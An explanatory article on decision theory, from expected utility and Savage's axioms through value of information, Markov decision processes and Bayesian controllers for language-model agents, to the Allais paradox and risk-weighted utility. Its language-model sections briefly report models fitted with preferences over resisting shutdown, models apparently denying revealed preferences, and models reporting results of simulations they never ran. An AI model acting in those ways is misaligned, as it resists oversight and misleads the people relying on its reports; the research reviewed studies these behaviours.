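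In expected utility theory, the shape of the utility curve accounts for an agent's whole attitude to risk. The theory has no separate term for disliking uncertainty, and some common patterns of choice, such as the one Maurice Allais published in 1953, do not fit any utility curve.

### Cycles and the money pump

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay at least a penny for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, but three pence poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

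The argument assumes that the agent considers each offer alone. An agent that knew the whole sequence could reason backwards. If it ever held B, it would swap B for A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A. It would therefore refuse the second offer and keep C, which it prefers to A and which cost it one penny. But foresight does not always protect such an agent. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a persistent trader whose repeated offers exploit even an agent that plans ahead.

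The money pump also requires a strict preference at every step of the cycle. An agent that cannot compare some options has no such cycle, so completeness needs a different defence.

### Deriving probability and utility together

Few real decisions come with known probabilities. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use a second version of the theory, subjective expected utility, when the probabilities are unknown. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this version its standard form in 1954, deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

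Savage's agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. One act, in an example from Thoma, is to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy. Savage requires the ranking of acts to be complete and transitive, and adds several further axioms:

- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes whenever event E fails to occur, the preference between them depends only on what they yield when E occurs. In symbols, let f and g agree outside E, and let f′ and g′ also agree outside E. If f′ matches f within E and g′ matches g within E, then f ≿ g if and only if f′ ≿ g′.
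- Stable tastes: the agent ranks two outcomes the same way whichever event they depend on.
- Stable bets: if the agent would rather bet on E than on F for one prize, it would rather do so for any other prize.
- Small events: if the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them leaves the preference intact. There must therefore be infinitely many states.

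The agent's probabilities are derived from its preferences between bets. Suppose it would rather win £100 if the boat is seaworthy than if at least one of two coin tosses lands heads, but would rather bet on at least one head in three tosses. If it is equally willing to bet on any sequence of heads and tails of the same length, its credence that the boat is seaworthy lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Comparisons with bets on more tosses can make this range arbitrarily narrow. Once each event has a probability, every act can be treated as a lottery, and a construction like von Neumann and Morgenstern's yields the utilities. The sure-thing principle serves the same purpose here as the independence axiom does in their construction. People violate the sure-thing principle in the Ellsberg choices, where they avoid bets with unknown odds.

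Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. If an agent is equally willing to bet £100 on rain or on dry weather, the theorem gives rain a probability of 1/2. But an agent with a credence of 1/3 in rain would bet the same way if money were worth twice as much to it in the rain, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. If this doubling applies to every outcome, the agent still satisfies all the axioms, including the one about stable tastes, so we cannot tell from its choices which description is correct.

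Sometimes the assumption is false, as when illness leaves a person less able to enjoy money. A theorist can redescribe the outcomes so that "£100 while ill" differs from "£100 while healthy". But Savage also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that gives the agent "£100 while healthy" in a state where it is ill.

### What the theorems leave open

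Neither theorem describes how an agent thinks. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes say only that the decision maker acts as if maximizing the expected value of u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. For example, an agent could store its confidence as a number from 1 to 10 and use a rule that subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before averaging. It would make the same choices as an agent that stored ordinary probabilities.

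The theorems also don't limit how complicated or pointless a utility function can be. An agent that cared only about the number of left shoes in the world could satisfy every axiom. Even the victim of the money pump has a utility function if outcomes are described finely enough, because "A, bought back from the trader" and "A, held from the start" can count as different outcomes. Such a function fits all the agent's past choices but doesn't help predict its future ones.

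### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug, receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented pairs in both orders, sampled several answers and counted how often each outcome won. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

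$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the difference between two averages into a probability, which is 50% when the averages are equal. If the fit is good, a single ranking accounts for most of the choices and the rest look like noise.

The fit improved with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The share of outcome triples with cyclic preferences fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and nothing otherwise. The gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.91. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose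 the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The researchers inferred this rate from curves fitted to many separate choices, and they note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

Critics pointed out that the order of the options sometimes influenced the answer more than their content did. Averaging over both orders makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. Defenders of the method regard this as correct, since a person with no preference might also always pick the first option. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that averaging can also produce a consistent ranking where there was none. They asked five models which of two moral violations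 was worse, using seven kinds of violation in 12 sets of questions. In 36 of the 60 sets of answers, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking, compared with about one in 400 for random choices. But only eight sets did so decisively, with at least 90% of the probability on the favoured side of every pair. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the departures from it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When they averaged everything, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same moral ranking. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

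Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the ones they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation weakened to −0.60 without the six models most biased towards options in one position. For professional tasks, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues still prefer the results that include every model, because they consider a choice that depends on position incoherent whatever its cause.

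A utility function that fits one list of outcomes well might also fail to fit new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, ranked from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with a stable utility function should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one against the same alternative. On average, 16 model configurations did this across all seven versions in 59.5% of cases, although they picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. Larger models did not do consistently better. With reasoning switched off, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%, from smallest to largest. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

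This test is strict because losing one more comparison out of 20 at any step counts as a failure. A curve without reversals still fitted the average model's results closely, with an R² of 0.93. The models therefore respond to improvements in an outcome, but not reliably enough to rank similar outcomes consistently.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found a similar contrast between coarse and fine rankings when they varied the task. Five models chose among 50 outcomes with no stated purpose, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, yet 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison of tasks. When the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and compared the ratio between each pair of outcomes' utilities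 across tasks, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair. These shifts undermine the idea that a model has a fixed exchange rate between lives wherever people use it, but they don't show that it breaks the axioms, because it could still be coherent within each task.

Most of these studies measure preferences but not beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Savage's setting. It elicits a model's probabilities along with its decisions, then estimates the costs that would best explain those decisions. Wang and colleagues summarize the result as moderate coherence.

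A utility function that fits an agent's choices well may still predict little about its behaviour outside those choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since they preferred work produced under a direct appeal to try hard 76.8% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns choices between lotteries, but it counts against treating the fitted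 utilities as goals that the models pursue in other work.

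## Gathering information and planning over many steps

The calculations so far cover a single choice made on the evidence at hand. Agents can often gather more evidence before they act, and what they do now affects the choices they face later. Expected utility covers both cases without any new principle, but the calculations soon become too large to carry out exactly.

### Decision networks

A decision network adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. A rectangle represents a decision, and the arrows into it come from the variables whose values the agent will know when it decides. A diamond represents utility, and the arrows into it come from the variables utility depends on. Howard and Matheson introduced these diagrams in 1984, according to *References and Further Reading* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook.

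The lecture *Decisions under Uncertainty* gives probabilities and utilities for the delivery robot that chooses a route and whether to wear pads. The chance of an accident is 0.2 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one. On the short route, the utility with pads is 35 if there is an accident and 95 if there isn't, while without pads it is 3 or 100. The expected utility of the short route is therefore 83.0 with pads and 80.6 without. The expected utility of the long route is 74.55 with pads and 79.2 without, so the robot should wear pads and take the short route.

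When an observation comes before the decision, the agent needs a policy, which specifies an action for everything it might observe. In the lecture's other example, a person hears a forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella. The prior chance of rain is 0.3. In dry weather, leaving the umbrella has utility 100 and taking it has utility 20; in rain, leaving it has utility 0 and taking it has utility 70. The lecture's figures for how often each forecast precedes each kind of weather give these results:

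| Forecast | Probability of forecast | Chance of rain given forecast | Expected utility of leaving | Expected utility of taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 0.084 | 91.6 | 24.2 |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 0.349 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| Rainy | 0.250 | 0.720 | 28.0 | 56.0 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only after a rainy forecast, and its expected utility is 77. The algorithm finds it in three comparisons, by picking the better action for each forecast separately instead of comparing all eight possible policies. With ten yes-or-no observations, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ policies but only 1,024 such choices. If there are several decisions, the algorithm works out the last one first, then the earlier ones in reverse order. This works only if the agent remembers its earlier actions and observations.

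### The value of information

The value of information about a variable is the increase in the network's expected utility from adding an arrow from that variable to the decision. Without a forecast, the person should leave the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 70. With the forecast, the expected utility is 77, so the forecast is worth 7. All of that value comes from the rainy forecast, because it is the only one that changes what the person does.

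The definition fails when the decision affects the variable to be observed. In the lecture's example, someone deciding whether to call the fire brigade would like to know first whether the truck will arrive quickly. Its arrival depends on the call, so adding an arrow from the arrival to the decision would create a loop in the network.

Onder's *Making Simple Decisions* works through a standard example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. An oil company can buy one of n blocks of ocean drilling rights. Exactly one block contains oil, worth C, and each block costs C/n. Since each block has a 1/n chance of containing the oil, the expected profit from buying one is zero. A seismologist offers to find out for certain whether block 3 contains oil.

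1. With probability 1/n, the survey finds oil. The company buys block 3 and makes a profit of C − C/n = (n − 1)C/n.
2. With probability (n − 1)/n, it finds none. The company buys another block, which now has a 1/(n − 1) chance of containing the oil, for an expected profit of C/(n − 1) − C/n = C/(n(n − 1)).
3. The expected profit with the survey is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)C}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{C}{n(n-1)}=\frac{C}{n}$$

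The survey is worth the same as a block. With ten blocks and £100 million of oil, the survey is worth £10 million, of which £9 million comes from the chance of finding the oil and £1 million from the chance of ruling out a bad block. These values hold if the company cares only about its average profit.

Onder adds that the values of separate pieces of information do not simply add up. Surveys of all ten blocks would be worth £90 million together, because the results of any nine reveal the tenth. Pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. For someone betting at even odds on whether two tossed coins match, seeing one coin is worthless, but seeing both guarantees a win.

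### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a standard agent's expected utility. Suppose a\* is the action the agent would choose without looking, and e is a possible result of looking. For each result, the best action is at least as good as a\*, because a\* is still available. Averaging over the results preserves this inequality:

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a \sum_s p(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_e p(e)\sum_s p(s\mid e)\,U(a^*,s)=\sum_s p(s)\,U(a^*,s)$$

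The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing. The right side is the expected utility of choosing a\* straight away, since summing p(e)p(s | e) over e gives p(s). The left side is strictly larger if some result with positive probability makes another action better than a\*.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the result in an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves (2022), in *Discussion*, credits Savage as well as Good, and extends the theorem to evidence that shifts an agent's credences without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth in poor light. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that act over many steps.

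*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) also gives a geometric explanation. The expected utility of each action is a straight line when plotted against the agent's credence. An agent that picks the best action follows the highest line at each point, so its value curve bends upwards. In the umbrella example, the lines cross at a 53% chance of rain. A forecast spreads the agent's possible credences around an average of 30%, and the average height of an upward-bending curve over several points is never below its height at their average.

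The theorem concerns expected utility, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. There is a 7% chance that the forecast is for rain but the day is dry, and the person then carries an umbrella for nothing. Good's proof assumes that the agent will condition on what it learns, that looking costs nothing and that looking does not itself change how well the actions turn out. The last assumption may fail for the oil company, because the price of the block may rise if rival bidders hear that it has commissioned a survey. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such restrictions.

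### Planning when the agent can see the state

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts repeatedly and can always see the current state. Richard Bellman introduced the model in 1957. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s,a) that the next state will be s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards if the agent acts as well as possible, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

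$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

V appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm called value iteration starts with a guess, usually zero for every state, and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose a robot is either sound or worn. A day's work gives a reward of 10 if the robot is sound and 2 if it is worn, and a sound robot that works has a 20% chance of being worn the next day. A worn robot stays worn unless it spends a day in repair, which gives a reward of −2 and always leaves the robot sound. The discount factor is 0.9.

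| Days left | Sound, works | Sound, repairs | Worn, works | Worn, repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 17.56 | 7 | 3.8 | 7 |

The first step leaves out future rewards, so the robot should work in either state, and the values are 10 for sound and 2 for worn. In the second step, working while sound yields 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 17.56. Working while worn yields 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and repair yields −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. A worn robot should therefore choose repair with two days left, but not with one. Each further step shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth, and the values approach 81.7 for sound and 71.5 for worn.

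### Planning when the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. It can still plan by treating its own belief, a probability distribution over the states, as the state of a larger problem. After taking action a and observing o, it updates belief b to

$$b'(s')\propto p(o\mid s',a)\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

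The agent does not need to store its past observations separately from its belief, which is the posterior distribution over states. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that for a single decision, the posterior is all that an agent maximizing average utility needs from an observation. The Bellman equation then applies with beliefs in place of states. The value it gives to an action that only gathers evidence, such as an inspection, includes the benefit of the better choices the action makes possible, so the value of information needs no separate calculation.

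Suppose the robot cannot see whether it is worn, and its credence that it is worn is 0.2. It then hears a squeak, which is seven times as likely if it is worn as if it is not, so its credence rises to 0.64. With two days left, repair is the better choice only if that credence is above 0.77, so the robot should keep working. A second, independent squeak would raise its credence to 0.92 and make repair the better choice.

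This method takes a lot of computation because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and because a plan must cover every sequence of observations. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 2³¹, or about two billion, different five-step plans. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard even over a finite number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, and theorists believe it also includes much harder ones. Practical planners therefore use approximations, such as looking only a few steps ahead.

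### A Bayesian controller for language models

Software that directs language models faces a problem of this kind when it chooses which model or tool to call next, when to ask a person and when to stop, since each call takes time and money. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this controlling layer should act consistently with Bayesian reasoning even if the models it directs do not. They think that making a large model Bayesian, by keeping a distribution over its parameters, would take too much computation. They also point out that next-word probabilities measure the wrong uncertainty, since they can be spread over many wordings of the same answer.

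Their main example is an assistant that writes a Python function. One component proposes code, another retrieves similar programs, a third checks for security problems and a fourth runs the tests. The controller holds a credence that the current candidate would pass all its tests (y = 1) and not fail any (y = 0). After component i returns message z, the controller updates its credence r:

$$r_{\text{new}}(y)\propto r_{\text{old}}(y)\;p_i(z\mid y)^{\alpha_i}$$

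The likelihood p_i(z | y) comes from records of how that component's messages matched the outcomes of earlier tasks. The exponent α_i is a reliability weight. A value of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a lower value reduces the message's influence.

The controller makes another call only if the expected gain is greater than the cost. Suppose a correct program is worth 100 points, the full tests cost 60, and the controller's credence that the program is correct is 0.5. Running the tests would lose 10 points on average, so without more evidence the controller should give up. A reviewer that costs 2 points approves 90% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones. It will approve this program with probability 0.55, and its approval would raise the credence to 0.82 and make the tests worth 21.8 points on average. The call is therefore worth 0.55 × 21.8 = 12 points, which is more than it costs. After one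 approval, a second independent reviewer is worth about 5.5 points. After two, a third is worth nothing, because the controller would run the tests whatever the reviewer reported.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The proposal cites tests in which language models break the martingale property, a rule that Bayesian updating implies. Before an agent sees new evidence, the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its present credence. In the umbrella example, the three chances of rain after the forecast have a weighted average of 30%. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) illustrate the rule with a drug trial. A model sees the results for 50 patients, invents results for the other 50 and makes a prediction. The invented results add no information, so on average they should not change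 the prediction.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data to see whether their predictions had the martingale property. Exact Bayesian updating requires this property, which means that a model's predictions stay the same on average as it conditions on data it generated itself. The property held over short runs of generated data, but over longer runs the predictions drifted. The drift rules out exact Bayesian updating in those settings, although it does not show how much worse the models' decisions would be.

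Later studies compare the size of each change in belief with what Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) defines a coefficient based on the correlation between the two. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies it to games with hidden information, where the models' coherence declined as play went on. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports, for simulated criminal trials, only moderate correlations with Bayesian posteriors for large models and weaker ones for small models. The models still deviated when prompted to use Bayes' rule.

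*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports better results, with GPT-4o and Claude giving posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But the test was easy because at least 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite, and any sensible way of updating ends near certainty on such evidence.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the proposal's premise. Models had to identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. The prompt supplied the priors and all the relevant distributions, so every step had a correct posterior. Without reasoning, every model did much worse than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. By the end, the average probability a model assigned to the true protein was more than 30 percentage points lower than the program's. With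 reasoning, newer models computed the posteriors almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program's performance.

A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Models without tools set the problem up correctly but reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a sound simulation and again matched the Bayesian program. Since a model from 2025 could do this, an inability to do Bayesian arithmetic is now a weak reason for using a separate controller.

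Consistency over time is a better reason to keep an explicit record of beliefs. Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above various ratings. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, an agent betting on the answers would have been open to a sure loss in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma. They conclude that models can do most of their own updating, but systems should still keep an explicit record of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

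### Does an explicit controller help?

Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, tested the code-writing example with six language models on nine benchmarks. The controller could consult a syntax check, a set of public tests and a small language model acting as reviewer, or pay for the full hidden tests. The researchers estimated how reliable each source was from separate data. Which method won depended mainly on the price of the full tests:

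- Below about a tenth of the value of a correct program, it was best to run the full tests on everything.
- Between about a tenth and the full value, a simple rule did as well as the Bayesian controllers or slightly better: run the full tests only if the public tests pass.
- Above that, the Bayesian controllers won.

Much of the controllers' advantage in the last result probably comes from giving up early, which the fixed rules could not do. If the full tests deduct more points than a correct program earns, running them loses points even on a program that is certain to pass. Planning three steps ahead beat looking one step ahead only when the model had at least about a 15% chance of repairing a faulty program. On two sets of programming problems, the controller's credence also ranked the likely failures of a separately controlled agent better on average than the model's own word probabilities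 did.

In one forecasting test, a language model's own probability updates scored higher than updates made with Bayes' rule. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web and revises a written summary of the evidence and a probability after each search. Murphy then replayed the same searches on 80 questions, using Bayes' rule to update the probability. A language model supplied the likelihoods by rating, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the starting probabilities scored 63.1, the best Bayesian version 65.7, and the model's own updates 70.4.

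The comparison even gave the Bayesian versions an advantage, because Murphy chose the reliability weight that worked best on those same questions. But the likelihoods were a model's rough estimates, whereas Papamarkou and colleagues want controllers to learn them from recorded outcomes, as the coding study did. Tests produce many such records for code, but one-off political questions have no equivalent, so the case for using an explicit controller on them is weaker.

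Papamarkou and colleagues accept that good prompts and fixed workflows work well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds these methods back. They expect this to change as tasks get longer and agents have more tools. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) suggests that models need help deciding when to use a tool. The models tested often misjudged whether a web search or a calculator would help, and a small controller that read their internal activity allocated a limited number of calls better. That controller was not Bayesian, however. It estimated whether the model needed help, whereas a value-of-information rule requires an estimate of how much a particular call would improve the answer, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict that.

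Others propose different decision rules for the controller, such as robust control, which guards against the worst case, or bandit algorithms, which try out options and favour those that might still prove best. These methods can do without a prior or a model of what each message means. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, divides questions between a cheap model and an expensive one. It aims to minimize cost while guaranteeing that the set of answers includes the true one at a chosen rate, provided that some sequence of calls would have produced the true answer. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that a credence lets the controller weigh the cost of each further question against its benefit, a trade-off that is hard to express in a worst-case rule. Their paper does not compare the two approaches experimentally.

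They also acknowledge that the controller's credence depends on the accuracy of its likelihoods, which may be wrong from the start or become outdated when a tool changes. Correlated evidence can also distort the credence. In the reviewer example, two approvals raise it from 0.5 to 0.95, but if the second reviewer is the same model with the same prompt and simply repeats its verdict, the credence should stay at 0.82. Giving each approval a weight of one half corrects this exactly, but it would undercount approvals from two independent reviewers, and the controller may not know whether its reviewers are independent. They propose recalibrating against outcomes, giving less weight to sources that may overlap and referring fragile decisions to a person. None of these remedies would let Bayes' rule find an explanation that is missing from the controller's list, such as the actual cause of a computer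 failure if the controller had not listed it.

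## Risk attitudes that expected utility forbids

In expected utility theory, an agent can dislike risk only if its utility curve flattens as its payoff grows. The French economist Maurice Allais thought this too narrow and devised a pair of choices to show why. He tried them on Leonard Savage over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, where Savage had come to present his axioms for expected utility. Savage's answers violated one of those axioms, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020).

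### Allais's choices

A person chooses between gambles A and B, and separately between C and D.

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of 1 million | Chance of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Many people choose A and D, but no utility function fits both choices. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 1 million at 1. Let v be the utility of 5 million. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1. This contradiction remains however much worse "nothing" is than the other prizes.

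The choices break the independence axiom. A and B both contain an 89% chance of 1 million, and replacing that chance with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Under independence, an agent that prefers A to B should therefore also prefer C to D.

### How often people make them

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". A manuscript version that includes two more experiments lists the results of each experiment. The table gives some of the results from experiments by John Conlisk, by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, and by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues. Its last two columns show the two patterns of choice that violate expected utility.

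| Experiment | People | Prizes | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk (1989), standard wording | 236 | Millions, hypothetical | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk (1989), gambles in stages | 212 | Millions, hypothetical | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller (2012), Dutch public | 401 | Millions, hypothetical | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller (2012), Dutch public | 524 | Up to $28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
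| Huck and Müller (2012), students | 74 | Up to $28, real | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues (2016), one version | 155 | Up to $23, real | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The Allais pattern is common when the prizes are huge and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see each gamble as a single list of probabilities. It tends to reverse when the risky option moves about as much probability to the worst prize as to the best, as in the Baillon experiment. Expected utility accounts for nine in ten of Huck and Müller's students, which Blavatskyy and colleagues point out is a good result for a theory. The reversed pattern also violates the independence axiom, so the Baillon result does not support expected utility.

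Allais also devised a simpler version, now called the common ratio effect. In *Making Simple Decisions: Utility Theory* (2011), slides from an AI course at the University of Massachusetts, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Most people take the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. Yet the second choice only divides both chances in the first by four, which cannot change which option has the higher expected utility.

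This effect is now in dispute. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes a 2024 challenge by McGranaghan and colleagues. They argue that dividing the chances by four also shrinks the gap between the options, so random errors can change more of the later choices and produce the effect even in people who maximize expected utility. When McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic effect.

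Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations can also mislead, and propose a stricter test of choices, in which the majority must switch. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% pass this test and 7% show a majority switching the other way. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, both figures are 10%. Experimenters have mostly used payoffs from a narrow range where the effect is strong, so the effect seems to be real but much less general than its fame suggests.

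### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. In this model, people judge outcomes from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and replace probabilities with decision weights. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, applies the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. With the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, a 99% chance gets a weight of 0.91, an 11% chance 0.195 and a 10% chance 0.186. Going from 100% to 99% therefore reduces the weight about ten times as much as going from 11% to 10%. The model predicts A and D if 5 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as 1 million.

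In a laboratory experiment by Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), subjects seemed to be averse to getting nothing. The researchers were testing the usual explanation, that certainty attracts people, and found little sign of it.

Kahneman and Tversky called the consequences of the behaviour they described "normatively unacceptable" and expected people to correct such choices once they noticed the inconsistency. The violation may also be slight. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) finds that shifting the probabilities in the independence axiom by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the common ratio choices with an approximate version of the axiom.

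### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that Allais's choices can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) motivates her view with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can represent either preference only by treating the second cup as adding less utility than the first.

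That curve also has strange consequences for large sums. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large.

Buchak's agent has a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, builds up the value of a gamble from the bottom. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. With outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ:

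$$\text{REU}(g)=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(p(\text{at least }x_i)\big)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big)$$

The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², the agent gives proportionally less weight to improvements that are less likely, and so cares more about how badly things might go. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, 1 million and 5 million, the results are:

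| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

The agent chooses A and D. With this r, it would do so whenever the utility of 5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. No convex r can produce the reversed pattern, B and C, so the theory would describe Baillon's subjects poorly, though Buchak offers it as a standard, not a description.

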